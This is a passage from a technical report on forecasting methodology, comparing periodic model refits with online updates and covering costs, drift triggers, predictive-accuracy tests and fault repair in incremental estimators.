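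Refitting appeared to matter more for blood platelets, which hospitals can store for only a few days. In *Demand Forecasting for Platelet Usage*, Motamedi, Dawson and colleagues (2021) forecast the next day's use at four hospitals in Hamilton, Ontario, throughout 2018. Average use was about 19 units a day. ARIMA and Prophet, two time-series methods, used only past demand, while the other models also used clinical data such as the number of patients with abnormal platelet counts. The table gives the MAE in units.

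| Model | 2-year window, refit every day | Every 7 days | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | 8-year window, every day | 8-year window, every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 7.37 | 6.43 | 7.96 | 6.80 | 4.84 | 5.80 |
| Prophet | 4.20 | 5.95 | 6.01 | 6.03 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| Lasso | 4.88 | 5.15 | 5.12 | 5.13 | 4.80 | 5.06 |
| Random forest | 4.59 | 5.17 | 5.42 | 5.84 | 4.59 | 5.50 |
| LSTM network | 4.54 | 4.97 | 5.20 | 5.77 | 4.49 | 5.34 |

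With a two-year window, moving from daily to 90-day refits raised the MAE by 27% for the random forest and the network but by 5% for the lasso. Motamedi and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that the lasso gains most from daily refitting and the other two are less sensitive. Their percentage errors support this conclusion, but those errors rise by about a third or more from daily to weekly refitting, even where the MAE barely changes.

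Several of the published RMSEs are also lower than the matching MAEs, which is impossible when both measure the same forecasts. Motamedi and colleagues report that errors vary less when refits are rarer, but they averaged errors over periods as long as the refitting interval, so the averages for 90-day intervals would vary less even if the forecasts were identical. The results suggest that some models lose accuracy within weeks, but the reported sizes of the losses are unreliable.

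### When rare refitting hurts

The drifting mean from the section on forgetting gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a fixed schedule should lose. Let r again be the standard deviation of the drift per step, divided by that of the noise. An estimate that is a steps out of date has an extra squared error of r²a. With a refit every m steps, the average extra error is

r²(m − 1)/2,

in units of the noise variance. The best effective sample size under forgetting is N = 2/r, and the estimation error is then 2/N. Dividing one by the other shows that infrequent refitting raises the estimation error by a fraction of (m − 1)/N.

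With an effective sample of 100 observations, refitting every 11 steps raises the estimation error by a tenth, from 2.0% of the noise variance to 2.2%. With an effective sample of 730 days, refitting yearly raises it only from 0.27% to 0.41%. A forecaster who uses two years of data because conditions change slowly therefore has little reason to refit every day. This result assumes steady drift and an effective sample size suited to the rate of drift.

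Models fitted to one series at a time may need more frequent refits. When Zanotti applied automatic exponential smoothing separately to each M5 series, both point and quantile errors rose steadily as refits became rarer, while the forecasts became more stable. A global model is fitted to thousands of series, so a few more weeks of data change it less.

Earlier work on exponential smoothing reached a different conclusion. Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) compared several schedules and forms of parameter update and, according to Zanotti, found that less frequent updates did not harm accuracy. Both results can hold, because the loss of accuracy depends on the series and on what the forecaster leaves fixed. A model whose level is still updated after each observation should lose much less accuracy than one that is completely frozen.

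Frequent refitting also helps more when the history is short. After 90 days, new observations make up 12% of a two-year window but only 3% of an eight-year one. In the platelet study, moving from daily to 90-day refits raised Prophet's MAE by 44% with the shorter window and 8% with the longer one. Prophet forecasts from a trend, seasonal patterns and holidays and doesn't take recent demand as an input, so its forecasts reflect recent demand only after a refit.

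After a sudden break, a monthly schedule leaves the old parameters in use for about 15 days on average. The next refit may still change little because most of the data in its window predates the break. The retail series contained no large breaks, so the case for monthly retraining doesn't apply to series such as electricity prices in 2022.

### Updates and refits for the same computing time

A fair test of updating should also compare it with occasional refits that use the same total computing time. Hirsch made this comparison with the joint model of 24 hourly electricity prices, estimated without a lasso penalty. In the October 2026 version of the study, Hirsch calls the result an efficient frontier, the best accuracy available for each amount of computing.

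The test covered 736 days, from late December 2018 to the end of 2020. Hirsch updated the model online every 1, 7, 14, 30, 60, 180 or 365 days, each time adding all the observations since the last update in one batch. The refits ran at intervals from 7 to 365 days and used either a rolling or an expanding window. Hirsch measured accuracy with the log score.

Updating or refitting more often improved accuracy. Updating scored better when computing time was short, and expanding-window refits scored better only when there was plenty of it. Refits on a rolling window were less accurate than refits on an expanding one.

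The table gives the approximate computing time for each schedule. Weekly refits took more than ten hours, and the times for the other refitting schedules assume the same average time per fit. The time for daily updates is the time for the first fit plus 736 times the average update time, and its range covers the three versions of the joint model without a lasso.

| Schedule | Fits or updates | Approximate time |
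|---|---|---|
| Update every day | 736 | 4 to 15 minutes |
| Refit every 365 days | 3 | 17 minutes |
| Refit every 180 days | 5 | 28 minutes |
| Refit every 30 days | 25 | 2.4 hours |
| Refit every 7 days | 106 | 10 hours |
| Refit every day (not run) | 736 | 70 hours |

Daily updating takes no longer than refitting once a year. This may explain why the study reports both that the two frontiers never intersect and that expanding-window refits perform better when more computing time is available. The frontiers can't intersect if they cover different ranges of computing time.

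Hirsch expects daily refits to be more accurate still. Refitting plausibly has an advantage because updates to this model are only approximate. One compromise is to update daily and refit every three months, which would add about 50 minutes to this back-test. The frontier does not include this combination.

There is little reason to update this model less than once a day. Each update takes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so skipping most of them saves a few minutes over two years but reduces accuracy.

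The poor result for rolling windows may depend on the test period. The test ended before the energy crisis, while old prices were still a reasonable guide, and a model with this many coefficients benefits from a long history. The frontier is also based on the log score, which favours this model, so it may look different for a trader who cares mainly about the expected price.

### Calendars and triggers

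Forecasters can refit a model on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or only when there is evidence that the model has gone out of date, such as a rise in its errors. Waiting for evidence should save computing in quiet periods and shorten the delay in refitting after a structural break.

Wette and Heinrichs (2024), in *OML-AD*, compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining when drift is detected. They did this while developing a method that flags anomalies, meaning observations that differ greatly from their forecasts. The fixed schedule retrained a model every 800 observations. The drift detector was ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent data and signals a change when the older and newer parts differ too much. They tested seasonal ARIMA and Prophet, along with an online seasonal ARIMA that takes one gradient step per observation.

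| Method | Sydney temperature, MAE | Seconds | Computer load, MAE | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ARIMA, never retrained | 6.36 | 58.9 | 6.72 | 6.1 |
| Seasonal ARIMA, calendar | 2.53 | 164.3 | 4.27 | 43.0 |
| Seasonal ARIMA, trigger | 2.50 | 344.8 | 1.21 | 31.0 |
| Prophet, never retrained | 16.31 | 2.1 | 8.03 | 0.6 |
| Prophet, calendar | 6.52 | 6.5 | 3.97 | 2.2 |
| Prophet, trigger | 2.59 | 12.1 | 10.02 | 4.4 |
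| Online seasonal ARIMA | 2.75 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.2 |

Retraining on a trigger had mixed results. For seasonal ARIMA, it hardly improved the temperature forecasts but reduced the error on computer load by 72% while taking less time than retraining on a calendar schedule. For Prophet, it reduced the temperature error by 60% but more than doubled the error on computer load, leaving it higher than with no retraining.

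On the temperature data, both triggered models took about twice as long as their calendar versions, so they probably retrained about twice as often. A calendar schedule with the same number of refits might have done as well. The online model was by far the fastest and had the lowest error on computer load, although its temperature MAE was slightly higher than that of the triggered models. The online model also differed from the batch model in its structure and fitting method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating.

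A change detector needs enough observations to distinguish a change from noise. Suppose it signals when the average of the observations since a jump differs from the old mean by three standard errors. A jump of one noise standard deviation typically takes about 9 observations to detect, and a jump half that size takes about 36. With daily data, a model on a weekly schedule would be refitted several times before the detector signaled the smaller jump. Using a detector to trigger refits is therefore most useful when scheduled refits are rare and breaks are large.

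Unusual observations can also cause false alarms. Wette and Heinrichs point out that an abrupt drift can look like an anomaly, while a gradual one may go undetected. After a true alarm, a refit on the usual window still gives most weight to old data, so the forecaster has to shorten the window or let the parameters move more freely for a while, as Obst and colleagues did at the start of the French lockdown.

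More recent work has done little to settle the choice. Zanotti suggests retraining when errors pass a threshold, but both of his 2025 retraining studies use fixed schedules, as does the 2026 version of Hirsch's frontier.

A trigger can also take account of what a refit costs. Let F be the cost of one refit, and suppose that each step since the last refit adds c to the cost of a forecast's error. Refitting every m steps then costs about

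F/m + cm/2

per step. The total is lowest at m = √(2F/c). At that interval, the losses from ageing parameters since the last refit add up to cm²/2, which equals F. The forecaster can therefore refit as soon as those losses reach the cost of a refit. With steady drift this works like a calendar, and after a break it calls for a refit sooner.

Forecasters can't observe these losses directly, because the losses depend on how well a newly fitted model would have done. They can estimate them by running a second model alongside the main one and updating it online, which takes little computation. The difference between the two models' errors is noisy, so forecasters should add it up over many steps before acting on it.

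### A worked choice

Suppose a grid operator forecasts demand every hour. Each outcome arrives on the hour, and the next forecast is due five minutes later. A full refit takes 20 minutes on a computer that costs $3.50 an hour, so each refit costs $1.17. An online update takes two seconds.

The deadline leaves no time to refit between the outcome and the forecast, but the refit can run in the background and supply the parameters for the following hour. Those parameters are then always at least one hour old.

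The MAE of a freshly refitted model is 100 megawatts, and in a back-test it rises by 0.02 megawatts for every hour since the last refit. Each megawatt of error costs $0.50 an hour, so c is one cent. The formula gives a best interval of √(2 × 1.17/0.01), or about 15 hours. In the same back-test, a model with hourly updates and weekly refits has an MAE 0.1 megawatts above that of a freshly refitted model. The table gives the daily costs.

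| Schedule | Computing | Extra error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit every hour | $28.00 | $0.24 | $28.24 |
| Refit every 12 hours | $2.33 | $1.56 | $3.89 |
| Refit every 24 hours | $1.17 | $3.00 | $4.17 |
| Refit every week | $0.17 | $20.28 | $20.45 |
| Update every hour, refit every week | $0.21 | $1.20 | $1.41 |

The difference between refitting every 12 hours and every 24 hours is so small that either can be chosen for convenience. Updating costs least here, but only while its extra error stays below about 0.3 megawatts, or 0.3% of the MAE. If updating raised the error by 1.5%, the largest increase in CRPS that Hirsch and colleagues measured with a lasso, it would cost about $18 a day, and refitting every 12 hours would be the better choice.

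Back-testing over a year takes 243 hours of computing with refits every 12 hours, compared with 22 hours for hourly updates with weekly refits. Testing 20 candidate settings would cost about $17,000 with the refits and $1,600 with the updates. Even an operator who plans to refit in live use could compare the settings using updates first, then run the two or three best on the live schedule before choosing one.

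## Testing an update scheme and keeping it sound in use

The grid operator's choice depended on how much error updating would add. A forecaster can't take this number from published studies of other models and series, so they have to measure it in a back-test and keep checking it in live use.

### Changing one thing at a time

The comparison starts with a full refit that differs from the online update only in how it computes the estimate. Both use the same first sample, forgetting factor, hyperparameters and days. Each of the other runs differs from this reference refit in one respect.

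| Run | Weights on past data | Hyperparameters | Parameters change | What the gap to the reference refit measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference refit | fading, φ | chosen once | daily | – |
| Online update | fading, φ | chosen once | daily | approximation |
| Rolling refit | equal, last N days | chosen once | daily | weighting |
| Retuned refit | fading, φ | chosen again at each refit | daily | tuning |
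| Monthly refit | fading, φ | chosen once | every 30 days | update frequency |

The rolling refit should use the window length that matches φ under the variance rule, so that both methods have the same amount of noise. The combined effect may differ from the sum of the four separate effects, so the forecaster should also compare the complete new scheme with the current one.

If the update is exact, its coefficients should match the reference refit's to many digits. If they don't, the code contains an error, and there is no need to measure accuracy yet.

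Hirsch and colleagues did not compare their electricity price models that use forgetting with a full refit, so it is unknown how much accuracy the approximation loses when older observations get less weight.

Daily reference refits may take too long, but a sample of them is often enough. A full refit doesn't depend on the previous estimate, so the forecaster can run it on just 50 scattered dates. For Hirsch's joint model, that would take about five hours instead of 70.

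On those dates, the forecaster can compare the two forecasts. If they are 60.0 and 60.4, their absolute errors can't differ by more than 0.4, whatever the outcome. The difference in MAE is therefore never larger than the average gap between the forecasts. Likewise, the difference in RMSE is never larger than the root mean squared gap, and the difference in CRPS is at most twice the average gap between the predicted quantiles. When the gap is tiny, the forecaster doesn't need a statistical test to conclude that the two forecasts are about equally accurate, although a rare large gap might not appear in 50 dates.

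### Timing both methods fairly

A single speed-up figure depends on the length of the test. Hirsch's formula gives a speed-up of 347 for the joint lasso model over 1,831 days. Over 30 days it would give 28, and over a very long test it would approach 429. The formula even gives a speed-up of 5 for a benchmark whose volatility part Hirsch could not update online. A report is clearer if it gives the tuning time, the first-fit time and the time per forecast separately, along with the total for the back-test.

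A comparison of updating and refitting should include tuning, because an update scheme often has more settings to choose, such as a forgetting factor or a second learning rate. It should also include the search for a penalty, using the same grid for both methods. The refit should have a warm start, since anyone who refits daily would use one.

A fair timing comparison requires running every model on the same machine, but that alone is not enough. El Mahtout and Ziel timed all their models on one laptop, but acknowledge that the comparison may not be fully consistent because their own models used warm-started updates and the two main benchmarks did not. They added the online additive model partly for this reason.

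Wette and Heinrichs ran each timing 100 times on a dedicated virtual machine. Repetition was worthwhile because the times varied. Prophet with scheduled retraining, for example, averaged 6.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 2.7 seconds. But the times exclude tuning, and the online and batch versions of seasonal ARIMA had different numbers of terms. The online model's advantage was much smaller in memory than in time. On the Sydney data, it used 22% of the machine's memory, while the batch models used 29% to 33%.

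In live use, the slowest update times matter more than the average update time. An iterative update may need many more sweeps on an unusual day, which could be when a late forecast does the most harm.

### What tests of equal accuracy can show

Let d be the loss of the updated forecast minus the loss of the refitted one, for the same outcome. The Diebold-Mariano test divides the average of d by its standard error. Older theory for such tests, including West's, concerns the forecasts that each model would make with its ideal parameters. An update and a refit of the same model may have the same ideal parameters, in which case those forecasts would be identical and there would be no difference to test.

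In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, Giacomini and White (2006) compare whole forecasting methods, including the model, the estimation procedure, the window and the weights on past data. They also test whether information available today predicts which method will be more accurate next time.

The working-paper version, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003), gives a simple recipe for forecasts one step ahead:

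1. Choose q indicators known at the time of the forecast, such as a constant and the latest value of d.
2. Multiply each indicator by the next value of d.
3. Regress the number 1 on these products, without an intercept, and multiply the uncentred R² by the number of forecasts.
4. Compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. With two indicators, the 5% threshold is 5.99.

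If the test rejects equality, the forecaster can regress d on the indicators and use whichever method has the lower predicted loss. The regression might show that refitting is worthwhile only in volatile weeks.

In the theory, the number of forecasts grows while the estimation window stays below a fixed maximum, so the errors in the estimated parameters never disappear and are part of what the test compares. With an expanding window, an update and a refit may converge to the same forecasts. The variance of d then shrinks towards zero, but the theory requires it to stay above a positive minimum. Giacomini and White therefore exclude expanding windows. Exponential forgetting also strictly violates the limit on window length, but the weights on the oldest observations become negligible, so a finite window approximates it closely.

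Giacomini and White also allow parameters that are estimated once and then kept, but this is a mistake. McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, shows why with a simple case. Suppose a series has a mean of 0.2 and a noise variance of 1. One forecast is always zero, which adds 0.04 to the squared error. The other is the average of the first 25 observations, which also adds 0.04 on average. But any one such average might be 0.3, which adds 0.01, or 0.5, which adds 0.09. Since the forecaster never re-estimates it, a longer test period only shows with more certainty whether that particular estimate was good or bad. The test eventually rejects equality even though the methods are equally good on average. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) presents the counterexample in the journal that published the original test. Anyone who tests a model that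 is never refitted should repeat the back-test from several starting dates.

Rolling windows also make values of d up to a window length apart correlated, even for forecasts one step ahead, because one unusual day affects every estimate until it leaves the window. In McCracken's simulations with rolling windows, the test usually detected a true difference less than 20% of the time, except with 1,000 forecasts, the largest number tried.

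In *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, Zhu and Timmermann (2020) go further and argue that Giacomini and White's conditional hypothesis can't be true for models with estimated parameters. Under squared error, two different forecasts are equally good on a given day only if the expected outcome is exactly halfway between them. If the update forecasts 60 and the refit 62, the expected price has to be 61, and it would have to equal the midpoint of the two forecasts every day. Failing to reject the hypothesis therefore can't mean that it holds.

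For the average difference, they suggest dividing the test period into blocks, averaging d within each block and applying an ordinary t-test to the block averages. In a simulation with skewed errors, a window of 30 and 1,000 forecasts, a test at the 5% level wrongly rejected equality 10% of the time with Giacomini and White's formula, 9% with a Diebold-Mariano test that allowed for correlation, and 5% with blocks. Zhu and Timmermann used only two blocks, which makes small differences hard to detect; using more makes them easier to detect, as long as each block is much longer than the span over which d is correlated.

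The details of the test can change the result. *ForeComp* (2026), which describes an R package for these tests, lists eight versions that treat correlation differently. El Mahtout and Ziel allow for seven days of correlation, which covers the weekly pattern but may be too short for parameter errors that last for months. Their printed formula adds up the 24 hourly errors before taking the absolute value, so errors of +10 and −10 cancel. A test used to compare MAE should average the absolute errors within each day.

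### Stating an acceptable loss in advance

A test may find no significant difference because it had too little data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends setting a margin before the test, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, and checking it against a 95% confidence interval for the difference. The grid operator's costs put this margin at about 0.3 megawatts, because updating was the cheapest schedule as long as it added less error than that.

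| 95% interval for the error added by updating, in megawatts | Significant difference? | Shown to be acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to +0.9 | no | no |
| −0.1 to +0.2 | no | yes |
| +0.05 to +0.25 | yes | yes |
| +0.4 to +0.8 | yes | no |

Only the upper end matters here, because the operator would be happy if updating reduced the error. Statisticians call this a test of non-inferiority. Showing that two methods are equivalent requires the interval to lie within the margin on both sides. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies a similar standard to efficiency, counting a method as more efficient only if its accuracy is non-inferior and the interval for its saving in some resource, such as computing time, excludes zero.

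The margin also determines how long the test should be. Suppose updating really adds 0.1 megawatts, and the hourly values of d are independent with a standard deviation of 2. The upper end of the interval then falls to 0.3 after about 385 hours. Correlated differences require a longer test, possibly several times as long.

### Faults that an update carries forward

A full refit on corrected data erases most past mistakes. Because an update builds on the previous estimate, a mistake stays in the estimate until forgetting removes it, and can stay permanently if the scheme doesn't use forgetting.

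| Fault | Symptom | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bad observation | one huge error, then a lasting bias | remove its contribution, or replay |
| Revised data | the gap to a refit widens after each revision | replace the old contribution |
| Late outcome | fewer updates than time periods | add it with its faded weight |
| Duplicated update | more updates than distinct timestamps | restore a saved state and replay |
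| Drifting scaling constants | poor forecasts after a change in price level | convert the stored sums to the new scale |
| New or removed regressor | several coefficients jump together | rebuild or reduce the stored sums |

In the least-squares example with one regressor, G was 9 and h was 18 when the pair (1, 4) arrived. If someone enters the outcome as 40, h becomes 58 and the coefficient jumps to 5.8 instead of 2.2. After a further pair, (2, 4), it is still 4.71, when it should be 2.14. To repair it k steps after the mistake, the forecaster computes

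h_new = h + φᵏ w x (y_true − y_wrong).

Here the correction subtracts 36 from h and gives 30/14 = 2.14. G needs no correction because it doesn't contain y. But if the model uses the past week's prices as regressors, the wrong price also appears in the inputs for the next seven days. The forecaster then has to replace those seven rows' contributions to both G and h.

It is easier to stop bad values before they enter the model. Wette and Heinrichs created artificial errors by converting some temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which turns 20 degrees into 68. A check for plausible values would catch many of these errors. When a value is suspicious but possible, the program can keep forecasting and delay the update until someone confirms the value.

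Data corrections can also cause errors in a rolling window. Suppose the program adds an outcome of 40, someone corrects it to 4 in the database, and the program later subtracts 4 when the row leaves the window. The remaining 36 stays in h permanently. The program must subtract exactly what it added, so it needs its own copy of the rows it has used.

Official statistics are often revised, so a back-test should use the figures that were available on each forecast date. Hännikäinen (2016) compared ways of choosing a window for US output and inflation, allowing for revisions, and found that an expanding window was often the most accurate after a recent break. The weighting runs are therefore worth repeating with unrevised data.

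A late outcome should enter with weight φᵏw, the weight it would have had if it had arrived on time. Forecasters sometimes fill the gap in the meantime. El Mahtout and Ziel replace missing fuel prices with the last known value, fill the hour missing in spring with the average of its neighbours, and average the two copies of the repeated hour in autumn. A live system should mark such values so that it can replace them later. It should also record times in UTC, because a duplicate check based on local time would reject the second copy of the repeated hour.

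Duplicate updates usually happen when a program crashes after an update and runs it again on restart. The sum of the weights may not show this, because with a forgetting factor φ it settles at 1/(1 − φ) however many updates follow. The program should therefore save an unweighted count of updates and the latest timestamp together with the new estimate.

Scaling constants need updating too. Welford's method of 1962, which Hirsch uses for electricity prices, updates a mean m and a sum of squared deviations S without the old data. For the nth value y,

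m_new = m + (y − m)/n, S_new = S + (y − m)(y − m_new),

and the variance is S_new/n. For the five prices at the start of the report, m is 50 and S is 40. When 58 arrives, m becomes 51.3 and S becomes 93.3, so the variance rises from 8 to 15.6.

The difficulty is that the rows already in G keep the scale they had when they entered. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a price of 60 counts as +1. If the mean later rises to 100 and the standard deviation to 20, the same price counts as −2. The forecaster can avoid mixing scales by keeping the constants fixed for a while and then converting everything at once. If the regressors include a constant, each new scaled row is a matrix T times the old one, so

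G_new = T G Tᵀ, h_new = T h,

provided the scale of the outcome stays the same. A neural network can absorb new input scaling exactly in its first-layer weights and biases. A kernel model needs a refit, because the new scaling changes its kernel values.

If the program stores G and h, the forecaster can remove a regressor from a least-squares or lasso model by deleting its row and column from G and its entry from h, then solving again. Deleting the row and column from the inverse P instead gives the wrong answer. With G = [5 4; 4 8], removing the second regressor should leave an inverse of 1/5, but deleting its row and column from P leaves 1/3.

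Adding a regressor requires its past values and their products with all the other regressors. Filling the new row and column of G with zeros means assuming that the regressor was always zero. This is right for the output of a new wind farm but wrong for a weather forecast that existed but was not used. In the second case, the forecaster has to rebuild G from an archive.

To correct a bad value in a neural network, volatility model or distributional regression, the forecaster needs to load the last checkpoint from before the fault and replay the corrected observations. Subtracting the value's contribution isn't enough, because the value also influenced every later update. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's complete state, including coefficients, stored sums, scaling constants, hyperparameters and the latest timestamp.

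With weekly checkpoints, correcting a fault from 60 days ago requires replaying at most 67 daily updates. For Hirsch's joint lasso model, that would take about four minutes, compared with at least 25 for a refit. Replay requires keeping past data even if the updating method doesn't, but storage is rarely a problem, since a year of hourly rows with 50 regressors takes about 3.5 megabytes. The forecaster may have to build the tools for checkpoints and replay because, according to Wette and Heinrichs, most frameworks for running models in production are designed for batch learning and often overlook the problems of online learning.

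### Shadow refits

A shadow refit is a full refit that runs in the background and doesn't affect the live forecasts. It uses the same weights and settings as the update, as the reference refit in the back-test does. Running it monthly is a reasonable start. If the gap between the update and the refit stays far below the margin for several months, the forecaster can run it less often.

Comparing coefficients is useful for finding faults, but large differences can be harmless. Suppose a model contains two nearly identical temperature forecasts. Coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 then give almost the same prediction as 0.1 and 0.9. For a linear model, the forecaster can convert the difference in coefficients, δ, into a typical difference in forecasts,

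√(δᵀGδ / Σw),

where G and the weights w come from the regression for the mean. This is the weighted root mean squared gap between the two forecasts over past data, and it requires no old rows.

That average can hide large gaps on rare days. The forecaster should also keep a fixed set of test inputs, such as a holiday, a storm and a very cold evening, and compare both models on them. If the models forecast the whole distribution, the forecaster should compare their outer quantiles in the same way.

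The following rule uses the margin from the back-test:

1. If the update should be exact and the gap is larger than rounding could explain, look for a fault. Correct the data and code before resetting, or the fault may return.
2. If the update is approximate and the average forecast gap is below the margin, keep it. The gap limits how much the MAE can differ.
3. If the gap exceeds the margin and there is no fault, update both models side by side for a few weeks and keep the more accurate one.

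A side-by-side trial of the updated and refitted models has to use new outcomes, because the refitted model has already been fitted to the old ones. The trial is especially important for neural networks, because a warm-started network can be more accurate than a refitted one. Comparing two refits from different random starts also shows how large a gap arises by chance.

Before the refitted model goes live, the program has to add any observations that arrived during the refit. It should also save the old state so that the forecaster can return to it if the new model performs badly.
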